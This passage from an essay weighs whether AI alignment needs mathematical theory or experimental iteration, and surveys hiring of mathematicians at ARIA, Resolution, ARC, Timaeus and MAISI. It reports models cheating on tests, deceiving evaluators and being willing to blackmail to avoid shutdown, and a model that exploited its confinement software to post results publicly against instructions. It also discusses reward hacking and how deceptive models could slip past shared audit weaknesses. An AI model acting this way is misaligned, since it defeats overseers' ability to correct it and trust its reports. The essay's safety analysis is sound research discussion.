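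Software is a much better subject for proof than biology, because people wrote the rules it follows. Focusing on software therefore answers part of Dickson's objection by avoiding the domains where it is strongest. But the rules are often incomplete. Manufacturers describe a processor's behaviour in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, and two chips that both follow the description may behave differently. Proofs about code also don't stop an attacker from tricking an employee into revealing a password. ARIA estimates that 30–40% of cyberattack costs come from attacks that rely on neither such tricks nor tampering with suppliers.

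In June 2026 Ammann made the case for the call in a letter, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. AI models that find security holes help attackers and defenders about equally, she argued, but defenders also have to install the repair, which takes time. A proof could rule out a whole class of holes at once, but until now proofs have taken too much work to be practical. The seL4 microkernel, the verified core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. Ammann thinks AI can reduce that work, since off-the-shelf models already write verified code for most tasks in one benchmark's easiest language.

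By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. A second round closed on 31 October, and ARIA planned to tell applicants the result on 30 November. It expected to support only a few more projects.

Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk that he broadly favoured using AI to write verified software, but that this was no substitute for work on AI safety. Much of ARIA's programme now uses AI to write verified software. Ammann can correctly reply that secure software limits what a badly aligned AI could do, and one of the new projects is about containing agents, but verifying a firewall doesn't make the AI behind it better aligned.

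### Work for category theorists and for verification engineers

The pivot did not end the grants that category theorists already had. When Ammann became director, ARIA said it was not changing the tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives. In August 2026, seven of the 22 theory projects were closed and 15 were active, including seven of the nine with category theory in their titles.

New openings for mathematicians may be scarce. ARIA has closed its theory call and committed all the money for tooling, and the programme ends in late 2027. The extra £18 million expanded the toolkit, but the thesis does not divide the sum between theory and software. Much of what the thesis describes is software, such as a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof and lets many AI agents work at once on separate copies. ARIA sought software developers for the original platform work. It is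 considering another call in 2027, which would be for applications.

The cybersecurity grants are mainly for people other than mathematicians. ARIA asked for experience in security, systems engineering and formal methods, and for evidence that AI already does much of the team's work. It said it did not want projects that produce only tools. A category theorist who studies the meaning of programming languages could be a strong member of such a team, but would need colleagues who can build and defend a working product.

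ARIA expected each team to have two to four people, so eight teams would employ only 16 to 32. A team may also budget up to £200,000 in each eight-week cycle on computing for AI that searches for proofs, money that might once have gone to hiring more proof engineers. Over six cycles that comes to £1.2 million, out of a grant of perhaps £3 million.

Outside ARIA, investors are paying for similar skills. Clark Barrett of Stanford, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore and the former investment executive Chris Hsu founded &Truth in early 2026, and the company has raised $70 million in seed funding (TrustList, *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*). Sequent, a London start-up, raised $2.2 million for a tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*).

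Most of this demand is for computer scientists who know logic and can write large programs. Some of them do research mathematics, but a very good programmer trained in a proof assistant could get many of the jobs. The work is also closer to software security than to alignment as the theorists of 2024 understood it. When ARIA's projects finish in late 2027, verification engineers can apply to companies like these, but most of the category theorists will probably have to look to universities or a new public programme.

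## Whether safety needs theory or whether experiments are enough

ARC, Timaeus and ARIA all began with the worry that good test results show little about behaviour in untested situations. Alignment researchers at the large AI companies share this worry, but most respond with more tests, better monitoring and quicker repairs. If these measures are enough, safety depends mainly on engineers and doesn't require mathematicians.

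### Why Resolution wants reasons in advance

Developers can observe a model in situations they control, such as training and chosen test environments, but they then use it in situations they cannot easily control, such as long tasks in the real world at large scale. When Resolution launched in June 2026, its founders said they wanted principled reasons to expect that good behaviour would carry over to those situations. They called most of the developers' methods "essentially reactive", saying that the methods work but give little insight into whether or when they will fail.

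Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said he expects a sudden shift when models pass human level, after which people will no longer be able to check most of what a model does and reward the right things. All of today's data come from before that shift.

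Irving gave an example from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. Its developers had trained it to answer factual questions without being racist. When they then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The interviewer suggested that more capable models would generalise better. Irving thought they might, but said nobody should rely on this as much as the companies do.

A Go program trained only against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent but fail against a better one. Similarly, a model whose supervisors can't judge its work may learn to satisfy them without doing the work well.

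The same problem could hold back a model's abilities, but Irving argues that developers can recover from failures of ability. One version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, looked superhuman when it played against itself but lost badly to a person, and its developers noticed and fixed the problem. A misaligned superintelligence might take over before anyone could fix it. For illustration, Irving supposed that each new generation of models had a 20% chance of each kind of failure. A company can repeat a generation that turns out weak, but the chance of getting through five generations with no alignment failure would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The calculation assumes that nobody catches a failure in time, an assumption the companies' researchers dispute.

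In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that he thought at least some parts of a system's design would have to rely on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt. Resolution's founders make a weaker claim. They are pursuing many ideas that might each raise confidence, but they know of none that is highly likely to succeed.

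### A better science of deep learning

Resolution's founders have two kinds of reason in mind. One would come from a better scientific understanding of training. If researchers knew how the data and the optimisation process determine what a network becomes, they could rule out some bad outcomes beforehand. Singular learning theory is one attempt to develop that understanding.

Irving would also like a simple mathematical model that reproduces two strange experimental results. In "subliminal learning", a model trained to like owls writes out lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to like owls too. In "emergent misalignment", a model trained to write insecure code without disclosing the flaws also starts to praise dictators. Irving suspects that a model's traits are correlated, so that training which changes one changes others. His mathematical model would describe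 a learner that trains on some data, then repeatedly generates new data and trains on them. If it reproduced both results, theorists could use it to study which training methods preserve good traits as a system becomes more capable.

Real training is far messier than this. Irving says a company may have thousands of ways of asking a model for data. But his background is in computational physics, where a theory of steel beams can work without describing atoms. He hopes a theory of alignment could similarly leave out the details of the network, though nobody has yet shown that it can.

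### Asymptotic guarantees and debate

The other kind of reason is an asymptotic guarantee, a theorem about what happens when training continues for long enough. For a chosen level of risk δ, it establishes that there is some amount of training N such that

P(unsafe behaviour after n steps) ≤ δ for every n ≥ N

The theorem may be of little practical use if N is enormous. Upper bounds on risk of 10/√n and 1,000,000/√n both approach zero as the number of steps n grows, but the first falls to 1% after a million steps and the second only after 10¹⁶.

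Debate between AI systems is Resolution's main example of a method that might have such a guarantee. Suppose an AI reports the total amount on 1,048,576 receipts to a judge who has time for only a few small checks. A second AI wins if it can expose an error. The first AI must give a subtotal for each half of the receipts, and the judge checks that the two add up to the total. The second AI picks the half it thinks is wrong, and the first splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they reach a single receipt, which the judge reads.

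If the total was false, at least one subtotal at every stage was false, so an opponent who knows the right figures can always find the error. The first AI can avoid losing only by being honest. A full guarantee would also require showing that training eventually produces AIs that play this well.

Now suppose that only one receipt is wrong and the second AI doesn't know the right figures. If it guesses at each stage, its chance of finding the error is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A computer can easily add up receipts, but a long argument about physics may contain a mistake that neither side can locate. Beth Barnes discovered this problem at OpenAI by having people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. After she fixed several other flaws in the rules, debaters on the wrong side began to win with long, plausible arguments in which even they did not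 know where the mistake was. Irving says this problem of "obfuscated arguments" still has no good solution. It could affect any form of scalable oversight, the use of AI to help supervise work that people cannot check for themselves.

Experiments on today's models can't settle how serious the problem will be. According to Irving, the models' accuracy decays after a couple of turns of debate, while people can argue for hours. A theorist can describe a much longer debate between stronger systems and ask whether the honest debater would still win.

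Resolution's founders do not expect to prove an asymptotic guarantee for neural networks. Such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms, but not for any powerful enough to become a superintelligence. The founders plan to make assumptions about the training process, prove guarantees under those assumptions, and then bring real training as close to the assumptions as they can. One obvious assumption is that training can reach the honest strategy. The founders say debate is useless if safe outcomes exist in theory but training never reaches them in practice. They also accept that experiments will always be able to add to the confidence a proof gives, because their proofs will concern toy versions of the problem.

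### The case for finding faults and fixing them

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* includes the principle of "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". The company once expected human-level AI to arrive suddenly. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and concludes that the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It adds that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones.

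MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* objects that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that outcome. This is an argument for delay, which creates work for mathematicians only if theory is the best use of the extra time.

Sam Bowman gives the most direct reply to the theorists in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, from April 2025. One of his premises is that "alignment theory is not tractable in the short term". He thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon understand misalignment well enough to predict reliably whether a particular attempt to align a model will work. He proposes to rely on trial and error instead, with many safeguards that resemble the bumpers on a beginner's bowling lane:

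1. Train the model with existing methods.
2. Audit it at several points, using many different techniques.
3. If a warning sign appears, find the approximate cause.
4. Go back to an earlier stage of the training, change it and try again.
5. Once the model passes, release it gradually and keep monitoring it.

Bowman thinks about half a dozen good safeguards would be enough for early human-level systems. If each of six audits misses a dangerous model 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all six will miss it about 0.07% of the time, but if the same trick fools them all, that figure rises to 30%. So Bowman's plan depends on a presumption of independence, much like ARC's estimates, and a model trying to deceive its developers would look for a weakness the audits share.

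Retraining after each failure also selects for models that can pass the audits. If five dangerous versions each faced six independent audits of this quality, the chance that at least one would pass all six would be about 0.4%. With only two audits, it would be 38%. Bowman acknowledges this problem and says that his approach largely gives up on principled, highly confident arguments for safety. He also says its main assumptions are likely to start failing once models reason much better than people do.

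The best evidence for iteration comes from Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, was nervous in early 2025 because models trained heavily by reinforcement learning were cheating on programming tests, deceiving evaluators and, in most cases, willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic responded by adding some training examples, new prompts and artificial data for its reward model. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 onwards, the measured rate of behaviour such as blackmail in Anthropic's models was essentially zero. Models from OpenAI and Google improved at around the same time, and none of this progress required a new theory.

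Leike's measurements come from one AI that puts the model in tempting situations and another that judges the result. He calls this very imperfect but the best measure available. A model might behave well only because it recognises a test, so Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests. The model became less aware of tests and less misaligned. If it had been behaving well only because it recognised tests, one would expect it to become more misaligned.

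In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the study of deep learning as "largely an experimental science". He agreed with the theorists that generalisation is the fundamental problem, but thought a satisfactory theory of it was unlikely to come soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. He therefore considered the ability to test alignment methods arguably even more important than the methods themselves.

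In a December 2025 discussion, *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, an OpenAI safety researcher traced the disagreement to two different questions about self-improving AI. One is whether any version of it would be safe, and the other is whether the particular path a company is on looks safe so far. The researcher thought experiments could probably answer the question about the particular path, and that answering it was also the best way to learn about the general one. The researcher conceded that this approach is riskier than settling the matter beforehand, but thought it more tractable.

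### What the tests missed

Both sides can cite a case from OpenAI in mid-2026. The company gave limited internal access to a model that could work for very long periods, the same one that had refuted the Erdős unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model then misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. In one task, it was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. Where earlier models had given up, it spent about an hour finding a weakness in the software that confined it, and then posted the results on a public website.

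OpenAI's response shows Bowman's procedure working as he intended. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

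But it worked because the failure was visible and did little harm. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other people had already seen the model's method and used it in their own work. The information was harmless, but if it had been dangerous, the pause would have come too late.

Iteration has also failed to eliminate reward hacking, a well-known fault in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task. Companies have tried very hard to stop it, but Irving points out that released models still do it. In September 2026 Pachocki described an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned. The near-zero rates measured in Leike's audits therefore don't establish that a model will show the same restraint everywhere.

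Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that researchers had so far met only the easy version of the problem. He noted that the misaligned models they had caught wrote down their bad intentions and misbehaved in invented scenarios where people could see it. Leike agrees that alignment is still on "easy mode" while people can read and understand what models produce. He reports that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 working on how to supervise hard tasks without clear right answers and made little progress.

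Hubinger therefore shares Resolution's goal of predicting how a model will generalise before anyone trains it. But he expects to achieve it mostly through experiments on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. The need for advance warning is a good reason to do more than test finished models, but it is not necessarily a reason to hire mathematicians.

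### Has theory ever changed practice?

Resolution's founders, who are asking others to support alignment theory, say that no nonprofit working on it has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. This is a serious admission, although it doesn't cover theorists at companies and universities.

Theory has better precedents if it includes careful reasoning without theorems. Today's reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Pachocki says OpenAI saw early on that if it rewarded only the results and never judged the chain of thought, a model would have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it applied this argument by hiding the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look good. Monitoring the chain of thought then became one of the company's most important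 safety tools.

The tool is becoming less reliable, partly because models mix their private reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. OpenAI learned this from evaluations. In the original argument, researchers had identified the condition the method depended on, but only experiments could show how far real models had moved away from it.

Scalable oversight also began as theory. When Irving arrived at OpenAI in 2017, the company's first attempt to train language models on human feedback had just failed, but Paul Christiano was already writing down alignment schemes that used language models to break problems into steps. Irving says all the leading companies now plan to use some version of models supervising models. But they choose among the versions by experiment, and he fears they will choose ones that stop working once models surpass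 human level.

Research on AI control aims to get useful work safely out of a model that might be misaligned. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving recalls that no developer had control defences when the UK institute began studying them. Researchers had to simulate the danger through games in which one team attacked and another defended. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors as defences of this kind. Researchers can therefore use experiments to prepare for a danger before it appears, without a mathematical proof.

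Hubinger's own record is some evidence in favour of conceptual arguments. In early 2023 he and his co-authors argued that a model trained only to predict text would remain a predictor and not develop goals of its own. This has held up as models have grown, and he has lowered his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from such training from 5–10% to 1–5%. He had put 20–25% on a different danger, that rewarding models for long tasks in the real world would produce agents that seek power and fake good behaviour. In late 2025 he thought companies had not yet done enough of that training to test the prediction. OpenAI's long-running model is closer to the situation he described, but it overreached in pursuit of the tasks people gave it rather than a secret plan.

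Reasoning in advance has changed practice several times, but it is hard to find a theorem about alignment that has changed how a company trains a frontier model. The people who decided to leave the chain of thought alone did not need research mathematics. Irving says the record is poor because hardly anyone has tried. According to him, the companies do almost no theory because they have come to trust experiments after decades of success. If he is right, which is plausible, the record is only weak evidence that theory can't help, though it still gives no evidence that theory can.

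### What would move each side

Bowman, who favors the experimental approach, says that if a company keeps retraining a model and it keeps failing in the same way, the company should change its plans and explain as well as it can why alignment looks intractable. He also wants researchers who know all the safeguards to try to build a deliberately misaligned model that gets past them. Success would mean the safeguards may be inadequate, but he considers failure only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in so many other ways. Discovering that a model already in use had passed every audit while hiding its aims would do much more damage to the case for the experimental approach.

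Theorists could also win the argument by making a useful prediction. Suppose two training methods look equally good in every current test, but Resolution proves, in a simplified setting, that one of them fails when the model becomes stronger than its supervisor. Suppose a company then finds the same failure in a large model. Irving hopes to give companies results of roughly this form. One such result would be a stronger argument for hiring mathematicians than any general claim about the limits of testing.

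A proof that a popular method must fail could be valuable too. Resolution wants to look for both solutions and evidence that alignment is hard, and Irving notes that complexity theorists already celebrate results showing that certain methods cannot settle their most famous problem, P versus NP. But a company would have to believe that the proof's simplified setting captured something important about its own models before it gave up a method that seemed to work.

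Evidence against the need for theory would have to come from models whose work people can't check. Irving says he is less impressed than company researchers by good behaviour so far, because the shift he fears may not have happened yet. His argument would be much weaker if reward hacking disappeared and didn't return as models became far more capable than their supervisors. Mathematics offers a partial test, because a supervisor who can't follow a long proof can still judge a debate about whether it is correct, and a proof checker can then establish whether the honest side won. If the honest side kept winning as the arguments got longer, obfuscated arguments would seem less threatening, at least in a subject where every mistake has a definite location.

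Some people at the companies already accept part of the theorists' case. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 461* in June 2026 that finding failures and working on them is roughly fine for today's systems, but that developers would definitely need better alignment techniques to be confident about AI that builds its own successors. Pachocki wrote in his September essay that he expects AI to drive more and more of its own development within the next few years, and that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

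## What employers ask for, and how many mathematicians work in the field

A few employers are hiring mathematicians, which suggests that the argument for theory has persuaded some people with money to spend. ARC has asked for mathematical ability since at least 2023, and Timaeus has gradually come to ask for it too. But headcounts still include only a few dozen theorists at most, in a field of several hundred people, and experimental work has grown faster than theory.

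### What ARC and Timaeus asked for

The clearest request for mathematicians came in the summer of 2023, in the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*. ARC needed people with a strong theoretical background more than it had in its previous hiring round, because its research had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It described the work as often somewhat similar to academic research in pure mathematics or theoretical computer science. Applicants did not need experience in alignment, and ARC listed no programming requirement. They took a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, had a short non-technical phone call, and spent a day at the office.

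ARC also invited visiting researchers for one to three months and expected about half of them to join full-time. It had three permanent researchers at the time.

In July 2024 Timaeus wanted two research assistants with strong Python skills and the machine-learning engineering skills taught in ARENA, a practical course for people entering AI safety, or an equivalent. It listed no mathematical requirement beyond a preference for a technical degree, and the technical interview was half an hour of coding, so a very good programmer with no research mathematics could have got either job.

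In early 2025 Timaeus asked its research scientists for a strong mathematical background and research experience. The first duty it listed, however, was running experiments in PyTorch or JAX, standard software libraries for building neural networks. In January 2026 Timaeus kept both demands and raised the minimum qualification from a bachelor's degree to a graduate degree or its equivalent.

Three months later Timaeus divided the scientist's job into three profiles. An experimentalist would scale the methods up to large models. A computational statistician would improve the samplers on which all of Timaeus's measurements depend. A theorist would extend the mathematics, preferably with a PhD in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science. For the theorist, programming was only a plus, especially experience with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.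 This was the first of the four advertisements to give a mathematician who writes little code a realistic chance.

| Employer and date | Posts | Mathematics | Programming | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center, summer 2023 | No number given | Strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science | No requirement | $150,000–400,000 a year for most people |
| Timaeus, July 2024 | 2 research assistants | No requirement | Strong Python, PyTorch or JAX, and machine-learning engineering | From $35 an hour, for six months |
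| Timaeus, early 2025 | 1 research lead, 2 scientists, 1 engineer | Scientists: strong background and research experience | Scientists: experiments in PyTorch or JAX | $70,000–140,000 a year |
| Timaeus, January 2026 | Scientists and engineers, no number given | Scientists: the same, plus a graduate degree or equivalent | Scientists: experiments on models with up to tens of billions of weights | $50–100 an hour |
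| Timaeus, April 2026 | 3 scientists, 1 engineer, possibly a lead | Theorists: PhD preferred, comfortable proving theorems | Theorists: a plus. Other scientists: PyTorch | $80,000–200,000 a year |

None of the four Timaeus advertisements required deep knowledge of singular learning theory. From 2025 Timaeus expected applicants to know something about its research, but evidently thought that someone with enough mathematics could learn the theory on the job. Until April 2026 it was much less flexible about experimental experience. An algebraic geometer who had never trained a neural network was therefore a worse candidate than a physicist who had trained several, even though the theory rests on algebraic geometry.

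Timaeus's April advertisement still didn't specify how many theorists it would hire. Timaeus had three scientist posts for the three profiles, and expected many of its best candidates not to fit neatly into any of them. It also wanted people who could direct AI research assistants, because checking the assistants' work had become a bigger bottleneck than doing it. Timaeus compared this to supervising graduate students, which favours mathematics professors over young programmers.

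The pay figures in the table are hard to compare directly. Full-time work at $35 an hour is about $73,000 a year, without paid holidays or health insurance. The January 2026 rates equal salaries of $80,000–160,000 plus about 30% to replace such benefits. The top of April's range includes a 25% bonus for working in Berkeley, Melbourne or London. Without the bonus it would be $160,000, so the underlying scale had apparently not changed since January.

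Job security may matter more than pay to someone with a permanent university post. Timaeus's January contracts depended on grants that lasted six to twelve months, and it could not promise anything longer until it had confirmed more funding. In April it was also preparing a fellows programme that would let tenured faculty and other senior researchers contribute to its research while keeping their academic jobs. The programme would not create new permanent posts.

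### What advertisements leave out

Both these employers exist to do mathematical research, so their advertisements are weak evidence of what the rest of the field wants. Mathematics would probably matter less in a fair sample, because it would include many organisations that run experiments.

An advertisement also shows only that an employer intends to hire. ARC paused hiring in January 2024 and expected to resume in the second half of the year. It had never said how many people it wanted, so outsiders can't tell from the advertisement whether it had found enough. Resolution's hiring target is much larger, but it too shows only intent until people have taken the jobs.

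Employers can also exaggerate their requirements or hire someone who doesn't fit the job description. An organisation may ask for a PhD in mathematics and then choose an applicant with a physics degree who writes good code, or advertise an engineering job and give it to a mathematician who learned to program. A list of new staff with their degrees and duties would be better evidence than advertisements. Some people also enter the field without answering an advertisement. They may move after talking to someone they know, or stay at a university and work on alignment with a grant.

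### Counting the theorists

The 2025 headcount estimated that technical AI safety had about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 600 in 2025. It lists its figures by organisation, so one can pick out the theorists, though its agenda categories are rough. Three active agent foundations groups have 8 full-time equivalents between them, ARC has 4, ARIA has 1, and Timaeus, listed under interpretability, has 8. Together they have 21, or about 3.4% of the 620 at active organisations.

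The share may have been higher before the return began. The same list shows MIRI with 10 people and a closing date of 2024, when its research effort ended. Together, MIRI, ARC and CORAL, a small agent foundations group that also existed before 2022, have 16 full-time equivalents, which would have been about 5% of the 300 in 2022. The comparison is crude because the list has one figure for each organisation, not each year. If it is roughly right, the number of theorists grew by about a third while the field doubled.

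The method's flaws matter particularly here. The compiler found organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool for searching the web, and estimated each one's staff after visiting its website. An academic who works on technical safety objected that this counts people at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. Many university researchers do such work without calling themselves safety researchers or belonging to a safety group. The list also mistakenly includes Apart Research, which supports new safety researchers, twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

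Such a count can easily miss university mathematicians. ARIA appears in it as one full-time equivalent, but its programme has 22 outside theory projects. If each project occupied two people full-time, which is a guess, they would add 44 people and bring the number of theorists to 65. That would be about a tenth of the field, although a fair comparison would also have to add all the university researchers who run safety experiments.

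Another way to count is by research agenda. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in the "Shallow review", an online review of AI safety agendas, estimates that between 1 and 10 full-time equivalents work on ARC's kind of problem. This range is too wide to detect growth, since it includes both ARC's three permanent researchers in 2023 and its 4 full-time equivalents in 2025, and would also include a team twice as large. The entry also lists work from outside ARC, including a paper by John Dunbar and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson that uses wide neural networks to study the no-coincidence conjecture. A headcount by organisation would not count either of them towards ARC's agenda.

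In April 2026, Timaeus described itself as a team of about 20, compared with 8 full-time equivalents in the headcount several months earlier. Some of the difference may come from counting part-time staff, and some of the 20 are engineers. Adding Timaeus's 20 to Resolution's future staff could count the same people twice, since the two organisations share founders.

### Counting papers

In 2026, researchers used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. The model labeled 2,328 of the 55,794 papers (4.2%) as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with that year's NeurIPS papers not yet included. The model also assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics, seven of which appear here.

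| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 | 12% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
| AI control | 9 | 0.4% |

Agent foundations is the only one of the 17 that corresponds closely to a theoretical programme, and it accounts for 27 papers in about seven years. Those 27 don't include all the theory, because a paper on the learning coefficient would probably go under interpretability, and a theorem about debate under scalable oversight. Counting the mathematical papers would require sorting them by method, for instance by whether the main result is a theorem.

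The number of conference papers is a poor guide to influence. AI control has only 9 papers, although OpenAI and Anthropic have deployed monitors of the kind its researchers study. The count also omits blog posts, reports and workshop papers, where much safety research appears. For instance, ARC published its matching sampling principle in a progress update on its own site.

The paper count supports the complaint about the headcount. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to a safety organisation or funder on the researchers' list, but in 2026 only 150 of 954 did. Most people who write safety papers now work outside the organisations that a headcount would search, and nobody has sorted them by training. They could include many more mathematicians than the figure of 21 theorists suggests, though the papers' topics don't suggest a large hidden group.

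### Places to learn

MATS is the best-known route into the field for beginners. Its Winter 2027 programme runs for about twelve weeks from January, mostly in Berkeley and London. MATS pays fellows $6,400 a month and covers their housing, meals and travel. It assigns fellows to streams led by mentors, who choose what to require of applicants.

ARC runs a stream for which mathematics is the main qualification. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, applicants need mathematical maturity and the background of a strong undergraduate in mathematics, physics or computer science at a top-20 university. Running experiments on small neural networks is optional. Most projects are theoretical, such as inventing an estimation algorithm or finding a counterexample to a proposed one. ARC also wants fellows who might join it full-time by September 2027.

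Among the other streams featured on the same page, only two are labelled "Theory", and many more are labelled "Empirical". Streams take different numbers of people, so we can't tell from this how the places are divided. But it is consistent with the headcount and the paper count, where experimental work is also more common.

Mathematical ability is not always enough for the theoretical streams. One theory mentor at MATS warns that an applicant with excellent mathematical depth but no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful or interesting. MIRI faced a similar difficulty in 2013, when it wanted great mathematicians to work on problems that were still mostly philosophy. ARC prefers people who can do productive research without a formal problem statement, which works against some very good mathematicians who do their best work on questions that someone else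 has already made precise.

Openings for established researchers have included short programmes. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* ran for six weeks at the University of Sydney at the end of 2025. Its organisers thought that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but had no clear way to enter the field. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, then ran a six-week residency in London in January and February 2026. According to its *Research Residency 2026*, residents worked on mathematical approaches to alignment with mentors who had already connected deep mathematics to experiments on neural networks.

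PIBBSS wanted its residents to carry on afterwards by raising philanthropic money for new research groups or other projects. This is a sensible plan for someone who already has a reputation. It also means the residency trained people for posts that did not yet exist and that they might have to create themselves.

These short programmes count as real demand for mathematicians, since somebody pays for them and participants get in through their mathematics. But they cost less than jobs and are less binding. If a professor spends six weeks on alignment and finds nothing to work on, neither the professor nor the organisers have lost much, but the field hasn't grown.

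### Jacob Tsimerman's move to OpenAI

Researchers have come to ARC by different routes. Jacob Hilton did a PhD in set theory, then worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback. Victor Lecomte worked on computational complexity at Stanford, where he earned his doctorate, and Mike Winer comes from statistical physics. Wilson Wu previously worked on applications of singular learning theory, so the new programmes recruit partly from one another.

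The most famous move came in July 2026, when Jacob Tsimerman, a professor at the University of Toronto, announced after the Fields Medal ceremony that he was going to OpenAI to work on AI safety. He had won the medal, often described as the Nobel Prize of mathematics, for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, a problem on the border of geometry and number theory.

Jacob Tsimerman had been worried about AI for some time, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper classifying the ways it might lead to the deaths of all or almost all of humanity. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026), he considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thinks the best place for him to work on it is a machine-learning laboratory.

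Tsimerman's case for using mathematicians is more specific. He told Be Giant, in *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are extremely comfortable trying to build something before they know the answers. He asks how to extract what a neural network has learned, and how it makes decisions, from the "pile of numbers" inside it. *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Tsimerman wants to apply the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to such questions. His December essay in *Time*, *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026), called mathematics critical to understanding a technology's theoretical foundation precisely and reproducibly.

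Comfort with open questions is a good reason to welcome mathematicians, but experimental researchers at the same company also work without knowing the answers. Precision is a stronger reason, because disputes over heuristic arguments and singular learning theory often arise from a missing definition, such as what makes an estimate "mechanistic" or what the learning coefficient means at a saddle point, and supplying definitions is part of a mathematician's job.

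Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* reported harsh criticism of Tsimerman for withdrawing from mathematical research. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, wrote on X, "It's like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager." Ambrogioni assumes that safety work will not use the talent that won Tsimerman the medal. That depends on whether OpenAI gives him problems that need proofs, and its chief scientist, Pachocki, regards the study of deep learning as largely experimental.

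Tsimerman may also have had reasons to leave ordinary research. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes him as loving above all to solve hard problems, and to solve them first, and as worried now that his field is in jeopardy. He had stopped taking graduate students who weren't engaging with AI. If other mathematicians share his fears for the field, more of them will look for work in alignment, whatever employers there want. The increase in applicants would then look like a return of mathematicians even if demand for them hadn't grown.

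His appointment is weaker evidence of demand than the publicity suggests, because almost any company would hire a Fields medallist, whatever it normally asks of applicants. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI began to hire less famous number theorists for safety work and let them keep working as mathematicians.

### An institute for visiting mathematicians

In September 2026 Tsimerman announced something closer to that, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which he co-founded and joined as scientific director. It will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with the developers of the most advanced models (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). Coefficient Giving provided the first $10 million.

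MAISI's first full research semester begins in January 2027. The institute plans to work much like a university mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures. It will begin by teaching visitors the existing theories. It will publish lecture notes and blog posts where peer review would take too long. Tsimerman told Be Giant that the institute would be thrilled if somebody else solved the problem before it opened.

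MAISI has no affiliation with any company, although Tsimerman had said in July that a laboratory was the best place for him to work. Its visitors will still be close to the companies' researchers and can find out how real models behave, which would be harder for a mathematician in Toronto or Melbourne. They will also be free to study questions that no company has asked.

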